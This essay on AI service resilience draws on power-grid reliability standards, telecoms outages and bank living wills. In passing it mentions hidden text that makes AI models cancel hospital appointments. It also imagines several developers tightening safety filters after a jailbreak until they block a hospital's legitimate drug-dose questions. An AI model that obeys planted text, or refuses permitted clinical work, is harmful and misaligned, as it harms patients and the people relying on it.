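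A civilian public body seems better placed to decide who hears about a flaw first and when. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. In the United States, a proposed amendment would establish the public catalogue of software flaws by statute within CISA and create a 15-member board to set its policy, according to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). But the catalogue mostly records flaws that people are ready to make public, and the harder decisions concern flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

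A central store of thousands of unrepaired flaws would be a target for hostile intelligence services. Anthropic's own store is already one. A public body could avoid creating another by leaving the technical details with the finder and the maintainer. It would need to know only which product has a flaw, how serious it is, who has been told and when the deadline falls. It could later use the hashes to check whether the company had reported honestly.

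Flaws in foundation models would be harder for such a body to handle. Suppose a researcher finds hidden text that makes three developers' models cancel hospital appointments. All three developers would have to know about the flaw before any of them made it public. They might have to retrain their models, then show that slightly reworded versions of the text no longer worked. Thirty days could easily be too short for that.

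## Electricity: from voluntary rules to binding reliability standards

Until 2005, an American power company could ignore its industry's reliability rules without paying a fine. The rules came from the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which utilities had set up in 1968, three years after a large blackout in the north-east. NERC could criticise a company that broke a rule but could not make it comply. Much of what AI developers now do to keep their services running, such as releasing updates in stages, is also voluntary. Congress changed the system for electricity after the blackout of August 2003.

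### The blackout of August 2003

Power lines sag when they carry more current, because the metal heats up and expands. At 1:31 pm on 14 August, a generator near Cleveland shut down, so FirstEnergy, the local utility, had to bring in more power from elsewhere. At 2:14 pm the alarm software in its control room failed, and the operators did not notice. At 3:05 pm a major line sagged into an overgrown tree and disconnected, although it was carrying less than half its rated load.

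The power moved to other lines, which also heated up. By 3:42 pm two more major lines had touched trees and disconnected, and smaller ones began to fail. At 4:06 pm a fourth major line disconnected because its protective equipment responded to a heavy overload as if it were a short circuit. Power then surged into the area by other routes, and hundreds of generators shut down to prevent damage. By 4:13 pm the collapse was essentially complete.

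The August 2003 blackout cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand in eight U.S. states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable. FirstEnergy broke NERC's rules by not returning its grid to a safe state after losing the first line. It also failed to warn its neighbours, and had not trained its operators properly for emergencies. The regional coordinator should have spotted the danger from outside, but its own monitoring software had problems. Cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed would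 probably have saved the rest of the grid, but the operators didn't know how serious the situation was.

The Task Force's first recommendation was to make the reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made reliability standards binding by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, an industry body develops the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews and approves them, as FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains. Either can then enforce the approved standards. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) as the industry body in 2006 and approved its first 83 standards in 2007.

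A team of mostly industry engineers drafts each standard. NERC publishes the draft for comment, puts it to a ballot and sends it to its board. FERC then approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to deal with a particular problem by a set date, but it cannot write the standard itself. Regional bodies audit the companies. The 2005 law allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the limit has since risen with inflation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the previous year.

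North America has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003, though luck and better equipment may be part of the reason. A binding system still has gaps wherever it relies on advice. After power stations froze in Texas in 2011, federal investigators recommended better protection against cold, but many plants froze again in February 2021. FERC approved two of the resulting cold-weather standards in February 2024, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*.

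NERC's cyber standards sort control systems into high, medium and low impact, based on how much the grid would be harmed if they failed or were misused. A control room that runs a large region ranks high, while most small sites rank low. Duties increase with the tier, and operators of high-impact systems must record the approved configuration and test changes before making them on live equipment. Operators must also ignore redundancy when judging a system's impact, so they cannot exempt a system because it has a backup. That is stricter than the British test for bank suppliers, where a good fallback weakens the case for designation, but it makes sense when one attack could disable both the system and its backup.

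Every two years since 2011, NERC has also run GridEx, an exercise in which utilities and government agencies rehearse their response to simulated cyber and physical attacks. Nobody attacks live equipment, so GridEx cannot find a badly configured server the way a CBEST test can. But it involves hundreds of organisations at once, and can reveal that two of them are counting on the same repair crew. In an AI version, hospitals, banks and developers could rehearse losing a major model for a week.

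### Surviving the loss of any one provider

The N-1 criterion requires a power grid to keep working after losing any single component. Grid operators apply it with software that repeatedly simulates the loss of each important line and generator, one at a time, and checks whether anything else would overload. If it would, operators must act before anything has failed, for instance by having one power station generate less and another more. After a real failure, they generally have about 30 minutes to prepare the grid to withstand another.

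Suppose three AI providers can each carry 50 units of work. If one fails, the other two can carry 100, which is enough when customers need 90 units but 10 short when they need 110. At 110 units, before any failure, the three providers have 40 units idle between them, no customer is waiting, and each company's monitors show a healthy service. Someone would have to add up all three companies' figures to see the problem, and at present nobody has that job.

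A shortage of 10 units could also grow, because programs often resend failed requests and the two remaining providers might then receive far more traffic than customers need. As in Ohio, the remedy is to cut some demand early. The providers could turn away free chatbot users before hospitals, but only if they had agreed on an order of priority and could tell who sent each request.

To serve 110 units safely, each provider would need 55 units of capacity, or 15 more in total than they have. If one unit takes 1,000 AI chips, and a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the additional capacity would cost about $394 million a year. These prices are only illustrative, but the effect of concentration does not depend on them:

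| Equal providers serving 110 units | Capacity each needs | Spare capacity in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 110 | 110 |
| Three | 55 | 55 |
| Five | 27.5 | 27.5 |

A market with two providers needs four times as much spare capacity as a market with five. A developer could use its reserve chips to train new models and pause the training when a rival fails, much as some factories get cheaper electricity by agreeing to switch off in an emergency. The main drawback would then be delayed research. The developer would still need to keep its customer-facing models ready to run on those chips, because loading them only after a failure would take time.

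Developers probably would not provide this reserve on their own, because each would be paying to protect its rivals' customers. Electricity users pay for reserves through their bills. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* (2026) describes a recent push to make large new users contribute to some of the costs they cause. By the same principle, a bank that wanted guaranteed service could pay a standby fee, while someone drafting emails could pay less and accept interruptions. Governments might have to pay the fee for public hospitals, which already pay for backup diesel generators.

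### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW after a cascade of about 90 seconds. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the final investigation in March 2026. Experts from two grid operators unaffected by the blackout led the 49-member panel, which included regulators.

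The panel found that the blackout had several causes. ENTSO-E (2026) lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in how plants regulated voltage, rapid drops in output, and generators disconnecting. *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (The Citizen, 2026) reports that the inability to control excessive voltage was a "key" factor. Generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When high voltage makes some of them disconnect, the voltage can rise further and cause others to disconnect.

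N-1 gives limited protection against this kind of failure because it covers the loss of one large component, whereas in Spain many plants reacted to the same condition within seconds. The rules on voltage also left a gap, because generation could be lost even when voltage on the transmission grid was acceptable. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* describes how small solar installations can be sensitive to high voltage even when the main transmission grid is within its limits. Data from manufacturers showed that many of the installations' inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, had switched off that day because of high voltage.

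Meeting reliability standards therefore does not always prevent collapse. Standards can prevent the failures they were written to address, provided that companies follow them and someone measures the right thing. Better voltage rules might well have prevented the Iberian blackout, and several of the panel's findings concern voltage control that engineers already knew how to improve.

AI providers could fail together in a similar way. After news of a dangerous jailbreak, three developers might tighten their safety filters on the same evening and all start blocking a hospital's questions about drug doses. Every provider would be online and meeting its availability target, and an N-1 calculation based on capacity would show plenty to spare.

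### Data centres become part of the grid

NERC's *Incident Review* found that about 1,500 MW of data centres disconnected from the grid at almost the same time on 10 July 2024. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., places the event in the part of Virginia served by Dominion Energy. Grid planners had worried mainly about losing power stations and had hardly planned for a sudden drop in demand.

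At about 7 pm a device that protects a power line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. The line switched off, then automatically tried to reconnect several times in case the fault had cleared. The attempts produced six dips in voltage within 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Many data centres had equipment that moved the whole site to backup power if it counted three dips within a minute, and the site then stayed on backup until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

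The grid was not in serious danger. Voltage rose to only 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off some equipment. The line's protection worked correctly, as did the equipment that kept the data centres' computers running. The weakness was structural, because many sites on the same grid used similar settings. NERC (2026) later said that planning studies had not predicted such events.

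Another 1,500 MW dropped off in February 2025. Then, on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure on one Virginia line led 2,970 MW of data centres to disconnect. Losing that load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss in its history, though the grid was not seriously harmed. The second wave resembled the Iberian cascade, except that users disconnected instead of generators. The same type of failure had happened two years earlier, and NERC had investigated it and published its findings (POWER Magazine, 2026), but that did not prevent a larger repeat.

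### How NERC brings in a new kind of company

NERC's standards apply only to companies in the categories it registers, which did not include data centres. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC asked whether they should. It issued a recommendation to utilities in September 2025, and the replies showed that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures for the risk.

NERC then issued a stronger alert on 4 May 2026, only the third of its level in the organisation's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) set out seven actions for utilities and grid operators, including collecting details of data centres' backup systems, testing new sites, and installing devices that record what happens during a fault. NERC also wanted a new study whenever an owner repurposed a site,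 for example by turning a cryptocurrency mine into an AI training centre. Utilities had to acknowledge the alert within a week and report on their progress by 3 August, but faced no penalty if they took none of the actions.

On 16 July FERC ordered NERC to file, by the end of the year, binding standards and the rules for registering data centres. The drafts would require data centres to supply technical data, keep in contact with grid operators, coordinate their protective equipment and record disturbances. In October, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the drafts cover computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

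The first batch leaves out the most obviously relevant duty, "ride-through", which means staying connected during a brief disturbance. PJM expects NERC to add this duty in 2027. Rather than wait, PJM (2026) asked FERC on 16 November to approve its own ride-through rules, to take effect on 16 January 2027. Existing sites would generally have a year to comply. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had been following them.

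NERC has extended its rules to new kinds of company before. In 2024 it asked FERC to let it register more of the wind, solar and battery plants that had been outside those rules. An AI regulator could follow NERC's sequence by first requiring developers and their largest customers to answer questions about dependence and fallbacks, then recommending specific repairs, and then writing binding standards for weaknesses that persist. But it would need legal power over a new category of company from the start. NERC spent much of 2026 creating such a category while the events grew larger.

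### Where the comparison with AI fails

Engineers can calculate where power will flow when a line fails, because the physics is well understood. A hospital has no comparable way to calculate how its discharge letters will change if it switches to another AI model, so it has to try the new model. Grid engineers had a smaller version of this problem in the data-centre events, when they could not predict how customers' equipment would behave until they knew its settings.

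Electricity is also interchangeable. A kettle works equally well on power from any generator, but a fraud check written for one model may work badly on another. In the earlier example, three providers each carry 30 of the 90 units of demand. If one fails, the other two have 40 units free, so the system passes the N-1 test. But if only 24 of the failed provider's 30 units work acceptably on another model without weeks of adjustment, customers who depend on the other six lose service even though chips are idle. An N-1 rule for AI would therefore have to measure how much work has a tested fallback, as well as how much computing capacity is spare.

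Those tests also go out of date quickly. A transmission line can stay much the same for decades, while a developer may change its model every month. If a bank needs six weeks to validate a backup that changes every four weeks, the backup will change before the bank finishes. The bank would need either a fixed version of the backup or a shorter test it could repeat after every change. NERC's idea of naming the changes that require a new study would help, as long as the developer reported those changes.

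Writing the standards takes even longer. In 2023 FERC ordered new standards for wind, solar and battery plants, and it was still dealing with NERC's proposals for some of them in February 2026 (FERC, 2026). At that pace, a detailed rule about a particular AI model or testing method would be obsolete before it took effect, but a rule that an essential service must recover within two hours of losing its model could last much longer.

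A grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second, but much AI work can wait. A benefits office can leave forms in a queue overnight without harming anyone, so it may need much less spare capacity than a control room or an emergency department.

### Standards that the industry writes itself

The argument for letting the industry write its own standards is that it has the technical knowledge. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) records that more than 100 volunteers worked on the investigation alongside staff from NERC and the regional councils. A government agency would struggle to employ that many people who know how protective equipment behaves in hot weather. AI regulators would probably have even more trouble, because much of the relevant knowledge is inside a few companies that keep it secret and pay their staff very well.

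The obvious worry is capture, where companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. The rules for data centres offer some evidence of this. NERC's first draft would have registered sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts. After receiving comments, NERC raised both thresholds in August, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). Ten neighbouring sites of 45 MW could now stay outside the rules, even if they shared the same settings and all 450 MW disconnected together. The small solar installations in Spain suggest that this problem can occur in practice.

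But PJM, which has to keep the grid stable when data centres disconnect, also chose 50 MW. NERC may have decided to start with the sites that matter most. The delay to ride-through rules looks worse, because it postpones the duty most likely to require data centres to change their equipment. The delay may still have an innocent explanation, since a badly chosen setting could damage computers. FERC's order did little to speed things up, because NERC had already planned to file by 31 December. The order mostly made the industry's own deadline binding.

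The American system has several protections against industry influence. The Task Force wanted NERC's funding to be independent of the companies it oversees (ACHR News, *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout*, 2004), and FERC now approves NERC's budget. Affiliated companies share a single vote in each section of the ballot, so a large group cannot multiply its influence by registering every subsidiary. FERC can also reject a weak standard, but must then wait for NERC to write a better one.

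An AI version would need stronger protections. NERC's voters include many utilities, large customers and public bodies with different interests. Companies also have a reason to vote for strict rules, because a neighbour that cuts corners can black them out. A handful of AI developers would have less reason to police each other, because one developer's outage sends customers to its rivals. Hospitals, banks and other organisations that depend on AI should therefore hold enough votes to pass a standard over developers' objections. The regulator should also be able to write a temporary standard if the industry misses a deadline, a power that FERC lacks.

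## Telecoms: outage reports, emergency calls and failed upgrades

Phone companies usually change their networks at night, when few people are calling. Several of the largest recent outages began during this routine work. Phone networks resemble AI services more than power grids do, because software controls most of what they do and their operators keep changing it. Telecoms regulators have also had to decide how large a failure must be before a company must report it, and what competitors should do to help.

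### AT&T, February 2024

At 2:42 am Central time on 22 February 2024, an AT&T Mobility employee added new equipment to the company's live network to increase its capacity. A colleague had misconfigured the equipment. The error spread to other equipment, and the network's safeguards disconnected every phone. By 2:45 am, AT&T customers in all 50 states had no voice or 5G data service.

In its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, attributes the outage to several missing safeguards. AT&T's procedures required a second person to review the configuration, but nobody did, and nothing prevented staff from loading an unreviewed change. Laboratory tests had not revealed the error, and equipment further along the network lacked a control that would have contained the error.

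AT&T removed the faulty equipment in about two hours, but full service took at least 12 hours to return. When the network reopened, all the disconnected phones tried to register at once and overwhelmed the systems that admit them. The outage affected more than 125 million devices. It blocked over 92 million voice calls and stopped more than 25,000 emergency calls from reaching 911.

AT&T restored FirstNet, its service for police, fire and ambulance crews, before its service for ordinary customers. FirstNet's equipment was working again by 5:00 am, but AT&T did not start telling those crews about the outage until 5:53. An AI provider would also need to readmit its customers in a planned order, because their programs might all resend hours of failed requests at once.

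That November the FCC published a reminder to the industry, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024), which concluded that known good practice would probably have prevented or limited the outage. The relevant advice had been available for almost a decade or more, but carriers did not have to follow it. AT&T now blocks maintenance work until someone confirms that the review is done.

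### Optus, September 2025

Optus, Australia's second-largest carrier, planned to upgrade a firewall at an exchange in South Australia, and three reviews of the plan missed a mistake. The six previous upgrades in the same programme had not required Optus to isolate any equipment, but this time an engineer chose to do so "to err on the side of caution". That meant locking a gateway that carried calls, which was safe only if staff rerouted the calls first.

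Optus's contractor, Nokia, did not receive clear instructions to divert the calls. Nokia then picked a 2022 procedure that left this step out, although it had used a newer one at the same exchange weeks earlier. Nokia also rated the job as having "no impact", so the plan did not get a deeper engineering review. Kerry Schott, who led an independent review for Optus, counted at least ten mistakes by the two companies, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecoms society.

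Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight on 18 September. Ordinary calls soon went through by other routes, but over more than 13 hours, 455 of 605 attempted calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, failed. The Department of Infrastructure's *DITRDCSA Opening Statement* links the failure to three deaths, while Michael West Media's *'Mistakes, gaps' during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports two.

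Alerts began within minutes, but Nokia dismissed the first as a side effect of the planned work. Checks after the change showed more calls failing, but staff missed the increase. Optus tracked Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which hid the failures in individual states. Five customers rang to report that they couldn't reach Triple Zero, but call-centre staff were following a script about immediate danger and escalated none of the reports. Optus did not make a test emergency call until South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 pm.

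Telstra, a rival carrier, runs the centres that answer Triple Zero calls. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra did not notice the outage that day. This was presumably because the centres have no record of calls that never reach them. At 2:52 pm Optus told the government that it had fixed a problem affecting up to ten calls. The department learned the full scale of the outage about 24 hours later.

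If an Australian phone's own network cannot carry an emergency call, the phone should "camp on" to a rival's. Phones did so for only 66 of the 605 calls. One likely reason is that Optus had set phones to stop trying its own network after 10 seconds, while other carriers allowed 150 to 600. Optus had shortened the limit to help one model of Google phone reconnect, but this appears to have made camping on less reliable for other models. Some phones also spent time searching for 3G networks that carriers had already shut down.

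A hospital that switches automatically between two AI models could have a similar problem. Its software might wait too long for the first model, or give up before the second had time to answer. The hospital would find this out only by testing the whole chain with the first model disabled.

### What Australia changed

The outage sped up reforms under way since an earlier Optus failure, in November 2023. A review of that failure had recommended a Triple Zero custodian to oversee the emergency call system. The government set up the office in March 2025 but gave it no legal powers until after the second outage. Parliament passed the law granting those powers on 28 October 2025, and it took effect three days later, according to the Triple Zero Custodian (2026). The law also raised the maximum penalties. The Australian telecoms regulator, ACMA, gained new powers to direct carriers to act (ACMA,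 2025).

New technical rules followed on 1 November. ACMA's *Access to the emergency call service during network outages* explains that carriers must "wilt", or shut down, a mobile base station that loses all contact with the core of its network and can't carry emergency calls. Otherwise, a phone that can still detect its own network may keep trying to use it instead of switching to another. In the AT&T outage, emergency calls failed on phones attached to AT&T's towers, while AT&T customers whose phones had attached to a rival's tower could get through.

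The wilting rule probably would not have applied to Optus in September 2025, because its base stations could still carry ordinary calls. Other new duties are more relevant to that failure. Carriers must stop their equipment from interfering with camping on, and test that emergency calls get through, including those made by camping on. They must send emergency services live information about outages, and report afterwards on how they will prevent another. The government also ordered ACMA to make carriers keep public registers of outages from mid-2026.

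Optus companies had paid more than A$12 million in penalties over the 2023 outage. In July 2026 ACMA (2026) took Optus Mobile to court over the second outage, alleging 1,005 breaches. Each breach carries a penalty of up to A$250,000, so the theoretical maximum is about A$251 million.

The new arrangements had their first big test on 8 July 2026, when Telstra staff restarted a device that keeps the network's clocks in step and it came back with the wrong date. Staff had followed the procedure, but nobody had documented an earlier change to the device's design. At the peak, the fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions. Telstra's chief executive, Vicki Brady, told senators that 59,321 emergency calls connected and 611 met an error, and that Telstra followed up all 611 (*Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*). Rival networks carried about 3,200 more emergency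 calls from Telstra customers than usual.

Only about 1% of Telstra's Triple Zero calls hit an error, while three-quarters failed in the Optus outage, but Telstra's total may include calls from places with little disruption. The reforms may have helped carriers respond to outages, but they have not stopped them. In September 2026, another Optus fault lasted 76 minutes and blocked 46 emergency calls, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026).

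### When a carrier must report

An American mobile carrier must report an outage to the FCC if it lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. An outage that cut off 30,000 users for 30 minutes would meet both conditions, but one that cut off 90,000 users for 10 minutes would be too short. AT&T's outage passed 900,000 user-minutes in under a second, so only its duration determined whether AT&T had to report it.

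A carrier must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering that an outage is reportable. It has 72 hours to file an initial report and 30 days to file a final one. An outage of at least 30 minutes that could affect a 911 call centre is reportable even if it falls short of 900,000 user-minutes.

The word "potentially" is important because counting everyone who could not have reached help gives a better idea of the danger than counting failed emergency calls. Few people call an ambulance in any given hour, so a count of failed calls would have made the Optus outage look tiny.

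Any fixed threshold still misses some serious failures. The Australian consumer group ACCAN objected to a proposal to define a significant local outage as one affecting 1,000 or more services for over six hours. In a remote town with a single network, losing 100 services could leave nobody able to call for help. Telstra's July outage also began below the threshold for a major outage and grew as people woke up and used their phones, so a regulator that waited for a large outage would have missed the first few hours.

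The American rule would work quite well for an AI service that stopped responding. The provider and its customers can quickly tell that requests are failing, and a two-hour deadline would be much shorter than those in current AI laws. But the regulator would have to decide who counts as a user. If 200 hospitals had one account each, an hour's outage would amount to only 12,000 user-minutes. Counting patients instead would give 6 million if each hospital was using the model to help treat 500 people at the time.

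### A threshold for wrong answers

The FCC's rule covers a significant loss of a user's ability to "establish and maintain a channel of communications". When an AI model gives worse answers, as Claude did for some users in 2025, the channel stays open. A model could recommend the wrong dose to every doctor using it for a week without adding to the user-minutes that the FCC uses to measure outages. *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares laws in ten countries and finds that telecoms rules hardly address AI faults such as model drift, even though carriers increasingly use AI to run their networks.

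A quality threshold could be based on extra errors instead of minutes. Suppose hospitals use a model to judge the urgency of 100,000 referral letters a day, and an update raises its error rate from 2% to 3%. That adds 1,000 errors a day. A regulator might require a report once the extra errors reached 5,000, which would happen on the fifth day. By comparison, a two-hour outage would only delay about 8,300 letters.

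Somebody would first have to notice the extra errors. If specialists rechecked 500 random letters a day, the measured error rate would vary by about 0.6 percentage points by chance, so they could easily miss a one-point rise on any one day. Over 5,000 letters, the variation falls to about 0.2 points and the rise becomes clear. To catch the problem by the fifth day, the hospitals would need to check about 1,000 letters a day between them.

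An overall average could also hide a severe local failure, as Optus's national figures did. If 2% of the letters were in Vietnamese and their error rate rose from 2% to 30%, the overall rate would rise by only about half a percentage point. The hospitals would need separate results for each language, type of patient and route by which requests reach the model. But if they checked 100 groups every day and raised an alarm whenever one got worse by twice its usual variation, chance alone would cause about two false alarms a day. They should probably repeat the check before reporting anything.

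| | Outage threshold | Possible quality threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | A user cannot connect | A wrong answer, or a refusal to do legitimate work |
| Size | Users × minutes | Decisions × increase in the error rate |
| How the operator finds out | Alarms, failed calls and complaints | Regular checks against known answers, on the live service |
| Stricter trigger | Possible effect on a 911 centre | Errors that could kill or seriously injure someone |

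Neither the developer nor the hospital could run this reporting system alone. The hospital knows which letters were urgent, but it sees only its own. The developer can see whether other customers have the same problem, but it usually doesn't know the right answers. The hospital could send its error rates to the developer, which would report to the regulator when the total crossed the threshold. A developer that didn't want bad news might avoid collecting the figures, so the law would have to require the checks as well as the reports.

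The FCC presumes that outage reports are confidential, which may encourage candour but keeps the information from customers. For AI, a regulator could publish which service got worse and when, so that a hospital could reopen the affected cases. The technical cause could stay confidential if publishing it would help an attacker.

### Help from a competitor

On 8 July 2022, Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, lost its mobile, home internet and business services across the country for about 26 hours. The outage affected more than 12 million customers. Many Canadians could not pay by debit card because the national payment network, Interac, relied on Rogers.

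The cause was another routine change. During the sixth of seven stages of an upgrade, Rogers staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the centre of the network, and the excess data overwhelmed the main routers. Xona Partners, consultants hired by Canada's telecoms regulator, later found that Rogers had lowered its risk rating for the work after the earlier stages went well. Engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because their management system ran on the same network.

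Rogers's rivals Bell and Telus offered to help on the day of the outage, but Rogers could not reach the systems it needed to transfer its customers. Rogers also told the regulator that no competitor could have absorbed all of its mobile users, who numbered more than 10 million. Rogers's radio towers were still on, so many phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to a rival's network for emergency calls.

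Canada's industry minister gave the carriers 60 days to agree on a plan. In September 2022 they signed a memorandum of understanding on major failures. A carrier whose network fails can ask the others for practical help, including emergency roaming, which lets its customers use the other carriers' networks. The carriers also agreed on how they would inform the public and the government.

The Department of Infrastructure's *Exercise Disconnect and Reconnect* (2025) reports that Australia's carriers agreed at a government exercise in October 2025 to negotiate similar arrangements. They were still working on them at the end of January 2026. In Canada, a minister's deadline seems to have helped.

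Roaming works because networks follow common standards and a phone call needs little more than a connection. AI models are much less interchangeable, so a developer could not take over all of a rival's work so easily.

Mutual aid for AI should therefore start with a service as limited as emergency calls. Hospitals could agree on a short list of essential tasks, such as picking out urgent referrals, and test them regularly on models from at least two developers. The tasks should be simple enough to move between models with little adjustment. A benefits office might include reading a claimant's name and bank details from a form, but leave out drafting a decision on a complicated case. Staff would do the remaining work by hand or postpone it.

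The contracts would have to be in place beforehand, because a hospital cannot lawfully send patient records to just any company at short notice. It would need an account, privacy terms and guaranteed capacity with the second developer. It should also keep its own copy of its instructions and test cases, since Rogers's experience shows how hard it is to transfer customers when the necessary records are inside the failed system.

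AI developers could adopt their own version of wilting. A developer that knew its model was giving corrupted answers could return a clear error for essential tasks, so that customers' software would switch to the backup. Partly correct answers may be more dangerous than none, because the hospital would keep using the failing model. But a developer that returned errors too readily could send thousands of customers to a rival at once, so it would need to warn the rival and move customers in stages.

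Competition law is a further obstacle, since companies that share details of their capacity and customers could use that information to fix prices. A government could reduce this risk by calling the developers together, as Canada's did with telecoms companies, and limiting what they share to what an emergency requires. Small developers might gain more from such a deal than large ones, because a small company could not handle many of a big rival's requests. A payment for each request handled would make the deal fairer.

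### Access for the police, used by spies

A 1994 American law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires phone companies to build their networks so that officials with legal authority can intercept calls. Every carrier therefore has a system that can secretly copy its customers' communications. This is a structural weakness even if the software has no bugs, because anyone who gains control of the system can copy those communications too.

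In late 2024, American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into at least nine US telecoms companies. China denied involvement. The hackers took call records, private communications of some people in politics and government, and information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. They could have learned from this information which suspected spies the United States was watching. In one case, a single administrator's account had access to more than 100,000 routers, far more than one account should have had.

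In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 of the 1994 law requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. The ruling took effect immediately, and the FCC also proposed requiring carriers to certify each year that they had a plan for managing cyber risks. Its chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, argued that the intrusions had shown the need for enforceable duties.

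Industry groups asked the FCC to reconsider, and on 20 November 2025, under a new chair, Brendan Carr, it voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. The new majority held that the ruling had misread section 105, which in its view concerns interceptions carried out at a carrier's switching premises and not the security of its whole network. It also called the ruling vague and ineffective, and noted that carriers had agreed to patch equipment faster, tighten access and share more information about threats. Anna Gomez, who voted against, objected that voluntary promises gave the FCC nothing to enforce if a carrier broke them.

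Carr's side had a reasonable legal argument, because a sentence about who may activate a wiretap is a weak basis for regulating every router. The practical case for withdrawing everything was less convincing, since the FCC could have kept a narrower duty to protect the interception systems, which the law plainly covers, and asked Congress for wider powers. The ignored advice behind the AT&T outage also gives some reason to doubt that carriers will keep all their promises.

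Governments may want similar access to AI services, for instance to read a suspect's conversations. If developers build it, they should keep it separate from the systems that staff use every day and require two named employees to approve each use. Outside testers should regularly try to break in. Developers should also limit what any one account can reach, so that an intruder with one stolen password could not read every hospital's records.

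## When the operator runs out of money: bank resolution plans, Bulb Energy and Character.AI

An AI service can have sound software and good security and still stop because its operator cannot pay for chips, electricity or staff. Bankruptcy law, whose main purpose is to repay creditors, then governs what happens to the company. A hospital that relies on the service generally has no right to insist that it continue.

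American law offers a failing company two main routes. Under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee sells the assets and the business normally closes. The parent of Builder.ai, which used AI to help build apps, entered Chapter 7 in June 2025, and Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* calls it the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle. Under Chapter 11, managers usually keep the business running while they reorganise its debts or look for a buyer. Suppliers generally cannot cancel a contract just because the customer has filed for bankruptcy, but the customer has to pay for whatever it uses after filing. If the company runs out of cash, or creditors would get more from closing the service than from running it, the service may stop.

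An AI developer may also own less than a buyer would need. Its code and data may depend on other companies' infrastructure, datasets and programming interfaces (Morgan Lewis, 2026), and Baker Donelson warns that some of the licences involved may not be transferable without consent. Customers have little protection. A company that has licensed software can often keep using it after the licensor goes bankrupt, but a bank that uses a model over the internet has no copy to run.

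### Living wills for large banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress required the largest banks to plan for their own failure. A resolution plan, or living will, describes how a bank could go through an orderly bankruptcy, and has a public and a confidential part, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). The eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones had to file plans by July 2025.

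The bank first identifies its critical operations, the ones whose sudden loss could threaten the country's financial stability, such as processing payments for other banks. It then lists the staff, computer systems and contracts that each operation needs. A payments business might run on a data centre owned by another part of the group, so the plan has to keep that part funded and staffed too. Bonuses can persuade key employees to stay, and contracts can oblige suppliers to keep working as long as someone pays them.

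The bank also has to estimate how much cash each subsidiary would use during the wind-down. The parent company must file for bankruptcy while there is still enough cash to cover those needs, so the bank has to choose warning levels in advance. In most of the largest banks' plans, only the parent goes bankrupt, and its shareholders and bondholders take the losses while the subsidiaries stay open.

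The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) judge the plans. If both find a plan not credible, they can order the bank to fix it and impose stricter requirements if it doesn't. In April 2016 they jointly rejected the plans of five large banks and gave the banks until 1 October to fix them (Federal Reserve, 2016). The FDIC also rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, but the Federal Reserve did not, so Goldman received no formal order. Four of the five banks fixed their plans. Wells Fargo did not, so the agencies restricted some of its activities until it did (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016).

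Ten years later, the same agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the eight largest banks' plans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). The banks have evidently become better at writing plans, but it is less certain that the plans would work, because none of the eight has failed since it began filing them.

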